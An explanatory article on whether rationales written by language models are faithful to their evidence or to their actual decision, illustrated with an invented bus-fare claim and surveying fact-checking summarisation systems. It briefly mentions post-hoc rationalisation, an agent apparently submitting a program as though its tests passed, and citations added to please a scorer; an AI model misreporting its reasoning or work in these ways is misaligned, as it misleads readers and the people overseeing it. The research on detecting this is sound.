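# Faithfulness of explanations written by language models, and summarisation as a way to ground them

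## Two things a rationale can be faithful to

Organisations use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide questions like whether a public claim is true or which of two summaries is better. Such a decision is a *verdict*, and the prose a model writes to justify it is a *rationale*. People read rationales to judge whether to accept the verdict. A rationale can read well and still misstate the evidence or omit what produced the verdict. Researchers call a rationale "faithful" when it avoids these faults, though most papers use the word for avoiding only one of the two.

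Much of the work on the problem comes from automated fact-checking, where a system takes a claim, searches for evidence, assigns a verdict such as "true" or "false", and writes an explanation of the verdict. Researchers in that field have tried having the model summarise material already on record instead of composing a justification freely. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes the usual form as a summary of the evidence, meant to demonstrate that the evidence justifies the verdict. A system can also summarise the steps it took to reach the verdict.

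### The bus-fare example

Suppose that a post claims a city cut its bus fares and ridership rose 20%. (The case is invented.) The only source is the transport authority's annual report. According to the report, the city lowered the single fare in March, ridership over the year rose 12%, and two new routes that opened in March account for part of the rise. A fact-checking system breaks the claim into three questions and answers each from the report:

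1. Did the city cut bus fares? Yes.
2. Did ridership rise? Yes.
3. Was the rise 20%? No, it was 12%.

The system has a fixed rule that a single "no" makes a claim false, so the verdict is "false". Each answer is an *intermediate decision*, a recorded step towards the verdict. The stored list of answers, with the passage each one is based on, is the *decision record*.

Some existing systems are built roughly this way. In *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025), one language-model agent generates questions about a claim, building on earlier answers, and another agent answers them. A third agent then uses the questions and answers to pick the most likely label. This last agent replaces the fixed rule in the bus-fare case, so even a complete list of answers doesn't explain how the agent got from them to the label.

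### Faithfulness to the source

A rationale is *faithful to the source* when the text the model was working from supports every statement in it. A *hallucination* is a statement that the source either contradicts or does not support.

The vocabulary comes from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark hallucinations in one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, and classified them by where their content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that isn't in it. One article covered Zac Goldsmith's selection as Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One model's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic hallucination that wrongly combined a name and an office from the article. Another called Goldsmith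 "Nigel", an extrinsic hallucination because that name doesn't appear in the article. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) defines the terms more simply, using "intrinsic" for content that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for content that adds to it. In the bus fares example, "the city raised its fares" would contradict the authority's report, and "the mayor has apologised for the figure" would add to it.

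A statement can be true of the world even if the source doesn't support it. One of the summaries correctly dated the London election to 2016, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues accepted true additions of this kind, but noted that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to texts based on a source, counting an unsupported statement as a hallucination even if it is correct. (It also uses "extrinsic" differently, for claims without support in what the model should have learned in training.) The stricter rule seems better for rationales, because someone who checks an explanation against the cited evidence can't check a true statement that came from elsewhere.

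### Faithfulness to the decision, and one word for both

In *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) use "faithful" in the sense just given. A footnote defines it as factual consistency between the explanation and the evidence, and by that standard 80% of the explanations they obtained from ChatGPT contained hallucinated details. They list nine types of error, including misrepresented names, events that are not in the source, and conclusions that go beyond the evidence. A reader could find all nine by checking the explanation against the evidence, and none concerns how a model arrived at a verdict.

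Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, instead call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the reasoning that led the model to its output, regardless of the evidence. This is *faithfulness to the decision*. In the bus-fare case, a rationale that is faithful in this sense has to give the wrong percentage as the reason, because the answer about the percentage produced the verdict "false".

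Both meanings are in use, sometimes in the same document. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithfulness in traditional text generation as support from the input, and faithfulness in reasoning as whether an explanation reflects the process behind the prediction. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe two lines of research that both use the term, citing Jacovi and Goldberg for one and Kim and colleagues for the other. They describe the first as consistency between a model's predictions and the reasoning that supports them, which is looser than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Any rationale that argues for a verdict is consistent with it, including a competent justification written afterwards. According to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), the existing tests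 of faithfulness detect only consistency among a model's outputs.

"Faithfulness" is also ambiguous in research on answers with citations. Some papers use "answer faithfulness" to mean that the cited document supports the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this citation correctness, and keep "faithfulness" for citations where the document also played a causal part in producing the statement.

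### Four rationales for one verdict

A rationale can have either kind of faithfulness without the other. All four rationales below support the verdict "false". The one at the bottom left comes from a different run, in which the model misread the 12% as 2%. Its answer to the question about the percentage was still "no", so the verdict did not change.

| | Gives the ground the system used | Gives some other ground |
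|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | "The city cut fares and ridership rose, but the rise was 12%, not 20%." | "Two new routes opened in March, so cheaper fares do not account for the whole rise." |
| **The source does not support it** | "The city cut fares and ridership rose, but only by 2%." | "The city never cut its fares." |

The new-routes rationale is the most likely to mislead a careful reader. A human fact-checker might well have raised the same objection, and the authority's report supports it. But the system's check didn't involve routes. If ridership had risen by exactly 20%, the system would have passed the claim despite the new routes. A reader who took this rationale for the system's reasoning would wrongly expect it to catch the next claim that gives a policy too much credit.

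The 2% rationale is wrong about the buses, but it accurately reflects how the system reached its answer. It misinforms a member of the public, yet it may be the most useful of the four to the engineer who maintains the system, because it exposes the misreading. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a doctoral thesis, argues more generally that faithfulness to a model's decision process should not be confused with giving a correct argument for the task, and that a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly will show the bad reasoning.

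Now put the 12% rationale into the run with the misreading. Every word is still true to the source. It no longer gives the system's ground, though, because in that run the system went by a figure of 2%. The sentence has moved from the top left of the table to the top right without changing. Wallat and colleagues have a similar case, in which a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that contains the fact. It may have taken the answer from the document. Or it may have had the answer from its training and then found a document to match, which they call post-rationalization. The output is identical either way. (Their definition of a faithful citation also requires that the document support the statement, so neither rationale in the bottom row of the table would qualify.)

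The two properties therefore need different evidence. A rationale can be checked against its source by comparing two texts, but checking it against the decision means comparing a text with a process. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on indirect measures. A decision record partly fills this gap by showing that the question about the percentage settled the verdict, but it does not show what happened inside the model when it answered that question.

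*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) splits faithfulness to the decision into two kinds. "Explanatory" faithfulness requires that the explanation reflect how the model decided. "Causal" faithfulness also requires that the prediction depend on the generated reasoning, which is possible only if the model writes the reasoning before it predicts. A rationale for the bus-fare verdict comes after the verdict, so it can describe the decision but cannot have contributed to it.

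Professional fact-checkers appear to want both properties. Warren and colleagues interviewed a small sample of ten, from five continents, and found a demand for explanations that trace the model's reasoning and point to specific evidence. Neither a summary of the transport report nor a list of the system's answers would meet both needs on its own.

### Why a convincing rationale proves little

*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful to anything. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that researchers often measured plausibility and called it faithfulness. Some systems attach a separate text generator to a model and train it on explanations that people wrote. This training pushes the output towards what people find natural, but doesn't tie it to the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant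 will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

They therefore recommend that researchers not ask people to rate faithfulness, because raters who understood how the model reached its prediction would not need the explanation. They also recommend against scoring explanations using human-supplied correct answers. A wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does, and correct answers bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done.

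Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. In their hypothetical example, a tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and so do better at their task, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning help with a concrete goal, as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

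The objection to human raters is weaker when a system keeps a record of its decisions. Anyone who reads the three answers can see that the new routes played no part in them, without knowing how the model works internally. The objection still holds for how the model arrived at each answer. It doesn't apply to faithfulness to the source, which people can judge by reading, so Kim and colleagues were justified in using human annotators.

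Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, use extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A copy of all the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, would be a perfectly faithful explanation but would convince nobody. Asking readers which words would have swayed *them*, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model. Lyu et al. add that if a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative seems to rely on "the" and "a", the explanation may be wrong, or the program may really work that way.

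### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg's other thesis is that faithfulness should not be a yes-or-no property. They had noticed a pattern in the literature, in which someone proposes a method of explanation and someone else finds a case where it fails and concludes that the method is unfaithful. Behind the tests they found three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
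- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Almost no method can satisfy these in every case, so a counterexample can nearly always be found. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, because different sorting algorithms return the same list by different procedures.

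A more general argument is that an explanation only approximates the reasoning process, so it loses information and must differ from that process on some inputs. This seems right, but it leaves open how many such inputs there are and how badly the explanation misleads on them, which is what a user would want to know. Jacovi and Goldberg propose grading faithfulness by model and task (a method might do well on film reviews and badly on question answering) or by region of the input, down to single cases. They left the formal definition to others. Later work has adopted the graded view, most recently *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), but Lyu and colleagues found no agreed formal definition in 2024, and Sun still describes validation as an open problem.

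The bus-fare rationales show what degrees of faithfulness to the decision might look like. A rationale that gives the 12% figure and omits the two "yes" answers is incomplete, but the omission matters little because one "no" was enough under the system's rule. A rationale that gives the 12% figure and adds the new routes as another reason is worse, because the reader cannot tell which reason led to the decision. Faithfulness to the source is easier to grade, since one can count the statements that the source supports.

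Researchers hold four positions on rationales written by models. Some want models to write rationales as summaries of the evidence, which a reader can check. Others want models to summarise the decision record, so that the explanation follows the steps the system took. A third group argues that generated rationales are justifications composed after the fact, however well they read. A fourth argues that a model's explanations of its own output, though imperfect, give real information about how the model behaves. They disagree partly on empirical questions, including whether summarising keeps unsupported statements out and whether an explanation that matches the recorded steps also matches what decided the verdict. They also disagree about whether the available measures can detect an unfaithful rationale, and whether training can make rationales more faithful or only better at passing the tests.

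## The case for writing explanations as summaries of the evidence

If a language model has to explain why the bus-fare claim is false without any source material, it can draw on anything in its training, and a reader who doubts a sentence has no particular document to check. If the model instead has to summarise the passages on fares and ridership in the transport authority's annual report, the support for each sentence must be in that report, where the reader can look for it.

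A fixed source also makes omissions visible. Anyone who has read the report can notice that a summary mentions the fare cut and skips the 12%. Nobody can list what a freely composed justification left out, because there is no fixed source to compare it with. In *Tell Me Why*, Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) instruct human raters to look for information in the explanation that appears in neither the claim nor the context, and for information in the context that matters to the verdict but is missing from the explanation.

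In its strongest form, the argument is that an explanation need not describe how the model reached its decision. A reader with a sound summary of the evidence can judge the claim herself, much as she could check a proof without knowing how the mathematician found it. On this view, the public needs explanations that are faithful to the source, and it is mainly engineers who need explanations that are faithful to how the model reached its decision. This holds only if the summary contains what the reader needs to judge the claim, and summaries from early systems often did not.

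Summarisation was also practical, because researchers had thousands of examples to train models on. Fact-checking sites publish long articles and often end them with a short summary of their reasons.

### Copying sentences and writing new ones

An *extractive* summary consists of sentences copied from the source. A program splits the source into sentences, scores each one and keeps the few with the highest scores. A sentence can score highly for resembling many others in the document, as in LexRank, or for resembling the claim. To measure similarity to the claim, a model such as SBERT converts the claim and each sentence into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and the program compares these lists. In a transport authority's annual report, LexRank might well give the highest scores to sentences on punctuality or staffing, if those fill most of the pages. Scoring by similarity to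 the claim would favour the sentences on fares and passenger numbers.

An *abstractive* summary is new text, which a language model writes one word at a time based on the source and the words so far. The model can write "ridership rose 12%, not 20%", which an extractive system could not copy from the report because 20% does not appear there. But the procedure does not confine the model to the source, and training makes additions less likely without ruling them out.

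*Hybrid* systems first extract sentences, then pass them to an abstractive model for rewriting. They did this partly because many summarisation models of the time accepted only 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), and many fact-checking articles are longer. If the extraction step leaves out a fact, the abstractive model cannot recover it from its input.

### Learning to select from fact-checkers' rulings

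Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) describe *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* as the first study of how to generate such explanations, and they treated the task as extractive summarisation. They used data from PolitiFact, an American site that publishes lengthy "ruling comments" on each political claim, followed by a short justification. After removing very short rulings, they had 10,146 claims for training and 1,255 for testing. The ruling comments averaged 904 words and the justifications 89, or about four sentences.

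Nobody had marked which sentences of the ruling comments belonged in an explanation, so the researchers constructed the training targets. For each claim, a program greedily picked the four sentences that best matched the human justification. It measured this with ROUGE-2, which combines the proportions of each text's two-word sequences that also appear in the other into one score, here from 0 to 100. These four sentences, the "oracles", received the label 1 and all others 0.

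ROUGE can score a false sentence above a true one because it measures only overlap in wording. If the human justification in the bus-fare case is "ridership rose 12%, not 20%", the true sentence "ridership over the year rose 12%" shares one two-word sequence with it and scores about 22 on ROUGE-2. The false sentence "ridership rose 20%, not 12%" also shares one, but scores 25 because it is shorter. On ROUGE-1, which counts single words, the false sentence scores 100. This weakness matters less for choosing oracles than for grading newly written text, because sentences copied from a ruling are at least genuine.

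Atanasova and colleagues then trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to estimate for every sentence the probability that it was an oracle. In use, the system prints the four sentences with the highest probabilities. A second DistilBERT model received the claim and the full ruling comments and predicted one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "true" to "pants on fire". Finally they trained a joint model for both tasks. Each task had some features of its own and some that it shared with the other, and training minimised a weighted sum of two errors:

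L = 0.9 · H(p_E, y_E) + 0.1 · H(p_F, y_F)

H is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model assigns lower probability to the right answer. The first term compares the sentence probabilities p_E with the oracle labels y_E, and the second compares the label probabilities p_F with the correct verdict y_F. The unequal weights brought the two errors to roughly the same scale.

Joint training improved the verdicts slightly. Macro F1, an accuracy score that gives all six labels equal weight and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.313 to 0.323. The explanations moved further from the human justifications, with ROUGE-2 falling from 13.51 to 12.90. (Copying the first four sentences of each ruling scored 6.96, and the oracles themselves only 22.23.)

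The researchers suspected that the sentences that resemble a fact-checker's justification might not be the ones that help a model predict the verdict. Consistent with this, a verdict model that received only the oracle sentences scored 0.300, below the 0.313 of the model that received the whole ruling, so the oracle sentences lacked something useful. The differences are small, but *JustiLM* (Zeng and Gao, 2024) later also found that joint training did not improve the justifications.

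Human readers' judgements of which explanations were better differed from the ROUGE scores. Three annotators ranked explanations of 40 claims. In a separate test, annotators tried to infer whether each claim was true or false from the explanation alone.

| | Explanation-only model | Joint model | Human justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank for coverage (1 is best) | 1.89 | 1.68 | 1.48 |
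| Average rank for overall quality | 2.03 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Both annotators inferred the correct verdict | 23.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% |
| Both annotators found too little information | 25.0% | 18.8% | 6.5% |

In one example, an opponent claimed that Representative Gwen Moore was the most absent member of Wisconsin's congressional delegation. The explanation-only model selected a sentence containing the question of whether this was true, but none containing the answer. The joint model selected the sentence stating that she had missed the most votes in the delegation. The annotators agreed with one another only weakly, so the rankings are modest evidence, but the example shows that text copied word for word from the source can fail to explain anything.

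The joint model prefers decisive sentences, but its explanation can still omit a sentence that decided the model's own verdict. The part of the model that predicts the verdict works from the whole ruling, and the four sentences printed as the explanation do not feed into it.

### Adding a rewriting step

In the same year, Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, moved from politics to a subject that requires expertise. They assembled PUBHEALTH, a dataset of about 11,800 health claims with explanations by journalists. In their hybrid system, SBERT selected sentences from the fact-checking article, and a summariser trained separately from the model that gave the verdict rewrote them.

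They also proposed three properties of a coherent explanation, which a program can test with a natural language inference model, one that classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. As Zarharan and colleagues restate them, strong global coherence requires every sentence of the explanation to imply the claim. Weak global coherence requires only that no sentence contradict it, with an allowance for claims that are false. Local coherence requires that no two sentences contradict each other. None of these tests uses the evidence, so "The city cut its bus fares, and ridership rose 20%" would pass all three as an explanation of why the bus-fare claim is true, whether or not the evidence supported it. The tests can find an explanation that contradicts its own verdict, but they cannot show that a summary is faithful to its source, and that faithfulness was the reason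 for summarising.

*Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) is the largest comparison of methods. It uses 6,451 claims from PolitiFact and 1,838 from Full Fact, a British site, each with its article and the fact-checkers' short explanation. The researchers tested every combination of ten ways of shortening the article, four abstractive models, three training set-ups and four methods of choosing the next word, for a total of 960 configurations across the two datasets. The ROUGE-1 scores below, again out of 100, are for the extractive methods and for one abstractive model, PEGASUS, given the sentences that SBERT selected.

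| Method | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences of the article | 34.7 | 25.8 |
| LexRank | 37.3 | 26.7 |
| SBERT, by similarity to the claim | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| PEGASUS, no further training | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| PEGASUS, trained on the selected sentences | 46.3 | 31.9 |
| PEGASUS, trained on the selected sentences and the claim | 47.6 | 35.5 |

An abstractive model not trained on this kind of text generally did worse than copying the right sentences. With training, it did clearly better than copying on PolitiFact and better by a smaller margin on Full Fact. Selecting sentences by their similarity to the claim was the best extractive method on both sites. Including the claim in the abstractive model's input helped further, even though the sentences had already been selected for similarity to it.

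This last gain could be partly an artefact. PolitiFact's explanations usually open by repeating the claim, so a system can raise its ROUGE score by repeating it too. Russo and colleagues found that, on average, 71% of a claim's words appeared in PolitiFact's explanation, but only 39% did once they removed the first sentence. However, the claim raised the score by more for Full Fact, whose explanations repeat it much less, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

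One of their examples shows that copying a source word for word can mislead readers more than rewriting it. A newspaper had claimed 1,400 deaths and a million injuries from Covid-19 vaccinations in the UK. The extractive system copied the claim and the official count of just over 1,470 deaths reported after vaccination, so a reader would probably conclude that the claim was true. The hybrid system wrote that the figures were technically correct but that a death reported after a vaccination is no proof that the vaccine caused it. Full Fact made the same point in its own explanation.

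Rewriting also introduced errors that copying could not. Russo and colleagues report that summarising a document reduced hallucination but didn't eliminate it. Their systems occasionally declared a true statement false, repeating a phrase that was very common in the PolitiFact training examples but had nothing to do with the article.

### Writing the summary before the verdict

In all these systems the explanation and the verdict could go separate ways, and Russo and colleagues' systems only wrote explanations. Gurrapu, Huang and Batarseh (2022), in *ExClaim*, connected them by making the verdict depend on the summary. They had first tried to generate explanations with GPT-2 and GPT-3, early models from OpenAI, which inserted irrelevant material that was not meant to be there. For a system that checks claims they considered this disqualifying, and they turned to summarisation. Their system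 has three steps:

1. BART, a summarisation model, condenses the evidence to between 75 and 120 tokens. It does not receive the claim.
2. T5, another language model, receives the summary and the claim and chooses between "supports" and "refutes".
3. A template joins the two into a sentence of the form "The evidence supports the claim because", followed by the summary.

The researchers withheld the claim from BART so that the summary would not lean towards one verdict. BART writes the summary before T5 produces a verdict, so it cannot fit the summary to that verdict. The summary is the only evidence T5 receives, so changing it can change the verdict.

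The verdicts were accurate, with a macro F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for T5 without the method and 0.81 for DistilBERT. The 0.323 that Atanasova and colleagues reported is not comparable, because they predicted six labels, including "half-true" and "barely-true", while Gurrapu and colleagues used only claims that PolitiFact had rated plainly true or false.

We can conclude much less about the explanation, since the template prints "because" however the summary relates to the verdict. T5 may have based its verdict on one sentence of the summary, the wording of the claim, or something it learned in training, and the output would look the same in each case. The summary may also omit the fact that settles the claim, since BART had no information about which fact that was. Its summary of the bus-fare report might read: "The authority lowered its single fare in March and opened two new routes.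 Ridership rose over the year." This is faithful to the source, but T5 has to choose between "supports" and "refutes", with no option for insufficient evidence, and would probably choose "supports", which would be wrong.

That risk was smaller in their experiments than it would be with an annual report. The evidence was the body of a PolitiFact article, without the paragraphs that cited major news outlets. It averaged 449 tokens and was written about the one claim being checked, so even a summariser that wasn't given the claim was likely to pick up the main point. The article's writer had also already reached a ruling. Gurrapu and colleagues recognised that slanted language in the evidence could let a model predict the verdict without learning the content, and a summary could keep that slant.

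Gurrapu and colleagues also used a T5 model for natural language inference to test whether the finished explanation implied the claim. It did in 27.9% of 601 cases, contradicted the claim in 29.9%, and did neither in 42.0%. About half the claims in the dataset were false, and a good explanation of a false claim should contradict it, so the contradictions aren't faults in themselves. The 42% is more worrying. The researchers suggest that the inference model may have performed poorly because they hadn't trained it on their data, or that the summaries may have held too little information to settle the claim. If the summaries did hold too little, the T5 model that gave the verdicts must often have reached the right answer by relying on something other than a fact it could have shown the reader.

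Russo and colleagues' systems produced better explanations when the claim guided both the selection and the writing, which suggests that withholding the claim makes explanations worse. Having the claim can help a summariser find the relevant fact, but it can also lead it to favour the facts on one side. Supplying the claim but withholding the verdict would be a reasonable compromise, though later systems have mostly not done this.

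### From fact-checkers' articles to the evidence itself

A more basic problem with the early systems was that they summarised existing explanations, in articles by professionals who had already gathered and weighed the evidence. No such article exists for a new claim. Zeng and Gao measured the effect by training the systems of Atanasova and colleagues and of Kotonya and Toni on fact-checking articles, then testing them on documents found by keyword search. ROUGE-1 fell from 35.0 to 19.3 for Atanasova and colleagues' system and from 62.1 to 47.2 for Kotonya and Toni's. On a measure of coverage and factual consistency with the human justification, their scores fell from 22.7 to 9.3 and from 50.7 to 35.8 respectively.

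Their own system, JustiLM, retrieves short passages from a large collection and writes a justification from them. It uses fact-checking articles only in training, to learn which passages matter and how to argue from them. Given just three examples and the retrieved passages, GPT-4 scored 25.0 for coverage and consistency, compared with about 15 for JustiLM. General-purpose models could now write the justifications, and the only part of the summarisation approach that remained was the restriction on what they could write from.

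Zarharan and colleagues put that restriction in the prompt. They had GPT-3.5 summarise each PUBHEALTH article, then gave the summary and the claim to a range of models with the instruction to explain the verdict "using only the context provided". In one set-up the models also received the correct verdict, and in another they had to predict the verdict and explain it together. Explanations tended to be better when the models did both tasks. Atanasova and colleagues' much smaller models had not shown this improvement when measured by ROUGE. An instruction is a weaker constraint than copying because a model can ignore it. The summary may also have left out information from the article.

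The older method of summarising fact-checking articles is still used almost unchanged to build datasets, where the articles already exist. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) describes models that extract evidence from French and German debunking articles and write justifications from them. In his doctoral thesis, *Through Smoke and Mirrors of the Post-Truth Era*, Russo (2026) starts with summarisation and goes on to systems that retrieve evidence when no article covers the claim.

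In 2026, CheckThat!, a research competition on automated fact-checking, introduced a task in which a system receives a claim, its verdict and the documents that the human fact-checker consulted, and must write a full article with citations in the text. The citations show the reader which document to check for each statement. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) reports that articles by language models still lag considerably behind those by experts, above all in building a coherent argument from the evidence.

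The system in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Truong and Tian, 2026), which came third of nine, resembles the 2020 hybrids. It discards empty and irrelevant documents, groups the rest by topic, and chooses the sentences most similar to the claim, with at least one from every remaining document. A small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, then writes the article from those sentences. The model has the verdict from the start and writes the article to fit it, which reverses ExClaim's order.

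In Truong and Tian's tests on 200 claims, switching from a plain prompt to one built around the verdict raised the score for accurate citation from 0.051 to 0.210. The score for whether the model's article implied the fact-checkers' own article rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. So giving the model the verdict helped it attach sources to its sentences but hardly helped it reproduce the fact-checkers' reasoning. Truong and Tian did not try a larger model in their pipeline, and a stronger one might do better.

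Truong and Tian's best result was a score of 0.902 for covering the supplied evidence, against 0.329 for the organisers' baseline. Part of that score came from a program that added citations after the model had finished. If the article named a document without citing it properly, the program appended a citation at the end. It also listed the discarded documents in a closing sentence as sources that could not be accessed. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these steps are meant for the automatic scorer and do not check whether a document supports the sentence that cites it. An unsupported citation is worse for a reader than none, because it sends her to a document that does not contain the evidence.

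The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) gives the model less to decide. The model writes the explanation from the claim, a set of verified assertions and the evidence for them, without seeing the debate or votes of the agents that assessed the claim. Withholding the debate prevents it from presenting an agent's bad argument as evidence, but also from telling the reader that such an argument swayed the vote. Ordinary code takes the verdict and citations from a stored ledger, so a mistake in the explanation cannot change them.

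## The case for writing explanations from the record of intermediate decisions

A system that stores its intermediate decisions can summarise that record as well as the evidence. In the bus-fare case, "the rise was 12%, not 20%" agrees with both the transport authority's report and the third answer in the decision record, while the new-routes rationale agrees only with the report. A reader can then check an explanation against the decision largely by comparing two texts, as they would when checking it against the evidence, and can find omissions just as easily.

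A record also lets anyone who disputes an answer change it, apply the rule again and see whether the verdict changes. In the bus-fare case, changing the third answer to "yes" changes the verdict from "false" to "true", while changing either of the other answers leaves it at "false". This shows, without looking inside the model, that the third answer decided the verdict.

This approach depends on what the system stores. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines a run of an AI agent as a sequence of steps, each with an input, an output, a time and a context. An entry in the audit record is only a partial observation of one or more steps. Anything missing from the record, such as the rule for turning answers into a verdict, will also be missing from an explanation written from it.

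Some recent systems record the rule they use to combine findings. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a fact-checker that asks independent automated readers closed questions and stores each answer with its source and strength. A fixed formula starts at even odds that the claim is true and multiplies them by a bounded ratio for each answer. For example, a ratio of 4 quadruples the odds, and a ratio of 1/4 from another answer would cancel that increase. An explanation could therefore report exactly how much each answer contributed. The system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* uses a simpler rule. It labels a claim "refuted" if at least one accepted finding refutes it and none supports it, and "conflicting" if there are findings on both sides. The program also logs any explanation that disagrees with the stored findings.

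Other systems have a model turn the record into prose. *TRUST Agents* (2026) includes an "explainer" that converts the intermediate outputs of a fact-checking agent into a report, with a summary of the process and numbered citations. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) applies the idea to agents in general. For each requirement of a task, the method records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met, and whether the log contains evidence for this. An agent might submit a program as though it had passed its tests, even though the log contains no test results. The written explanation would describe that mismatch, which the agent's own account might well omit.

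### From ten questions to a verdict

Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, describe a system that shows journalists the output of every step. It has eight modules:

1. GPT-4o writes ten yes/no questions about the claim, with a justification for each. It writes five on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false.
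2. A program searches the web for each question and keeps the text of the top ten pages. It excludes fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim.
3. A program condenses each page, using the similarity between its text and the question.
4. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, merges the ten condensed pages into one text explanation per question, with instructions to use only the text provided.
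5. GPT-4o mini answers each question from its explanation with a single word: "yes", "no" or "unverified".
6. A classifier picks one of PolitiFact's six labels for the claim.
7. GPT-4o mini writes an article explaining the label.
8. A program condenses the article into a summary.

One of their claims is that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying Covid-related federal unemployment benefits. One of the five supporting questions, which assume the claim is true, is whether Wisconsin was the last state to do so. An opposing question is whether records show another state starting later. A "yes" counts for the claim on the supporting question and against it on the opposing one.

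The classifier receives only the number of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers to the supporting questions and the same three counts for the opposing questions, not which answer each question got. Ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 patterns of answers but only 441 different sets of counts. In the bus-fare case, a "no" to "Was the rise 20%?" would count as much as a "no" to a trivial question.

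The verdicts were still better than those of an earlier system on claims from the same test set. Altoe and colleagues use "soft accuracy", which counts a label as correct if it is at most one place from the fact-checkers' label on the scale. The verdicts scored 0.80, against 0.68 for the earlier system. The measure is generous, since always choosing "half-true" would score 0.50 if the six labels were equally common. On a mixed set of 414 claims from three fact-checking organisations, with five labels, the best result was 0.70, even after the researchers removed two difficult kinds of claim. Always choosing the middle label would score 0.60 if the five labels were equally common.

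### One set of texts, two verdicts

The article writer in step 7 receives the questions, the text explanations from step 4 and the label, but not the one-word answers or the counts. The classifier receives the counts and none of the texts. Only the label passes from the part of the system that decides to the part that explains, so the writer has to infer why the claim deserves that label.

Suppose that the system has answered nine of its ten questions about the bus fares. The last is a supporting question, "Did cheaper fares raise ridership?", and its text explanation reads: "Ridership rose 12% in the year of the fare cut. Two new routes account for part of the rise." GPT-4o mini could reasonably answer "yes", because the routes account for only part of the rise. It could also answer "unverified", because the report doesn't attribute the rest to fares. A small change to the prompt might tip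 it one way or the other. With "yes", the supporting questions have four yeses and one no, and with "unverified" they have three yeses, one no and one unverified. Let the classifier label the claim "half-true" in the one case and "false" in the other. (The counts and labels are invented, but any classifier has to draw such lines somewhere.)

| Label given to the writer | What it could write from the same texts |
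|---|---|
| Half-true | "The city cut its single fare and ridership rose that year, but the rise was 12%, not 20%." |
| False | "Ridership rose 12%, not 20%, and two new routes account for part of that." |

The authority's report fully supports both versions. Neither version mentions the answer that separated the two runs, and the writer could not have mentioned it, because its inputs were identical except for the label. Truong and Tian suspect that a model without the verdict has to infer a conclusion before it can write towards it, whereas Altoe and colleagues' writer has the conclusion and must infer the reasons.

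Giving the writer the answers and counts would close part of this gap with almost no extra effort. The rest of the gap comes from the classifier, which learned from 539 claims how to turn counts into labels. For a single classifier, one could compute the label for each of the 441 possible inputs and store these labels with the record. An explanation could then accurately state that one more "yes" would have changed "false" to "half-true". The most elaborate version of the system would need a longer record, because it also uses a language model to sort claims by subject and sends some of them to a separate classifier.

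### What 103 journalists judged

Altoe and colleagues recruited 103 journalists online, 93% of whom had fact-checking experience. They read a description of the process, with a diagram and a worked example, and rated it. For five claims, they then rated the system's ten questions, two of its text explanations with their one-word answers, and its final summary with the verdict.

Participants' ratings were mostly favourable. About 92% rated the process at least adequately explainable, and 86% rated the summaries' support for the verdict at least adequate, with an average support rating of 3.57 out of 5. Participants rated the generated summaries above the professional fact-checkers' summaries for credibility and rigour 60% of the time. Yet only 67% judged the two factually aligned, so some participants may have preferred summaries that departed from the professionals' facts.

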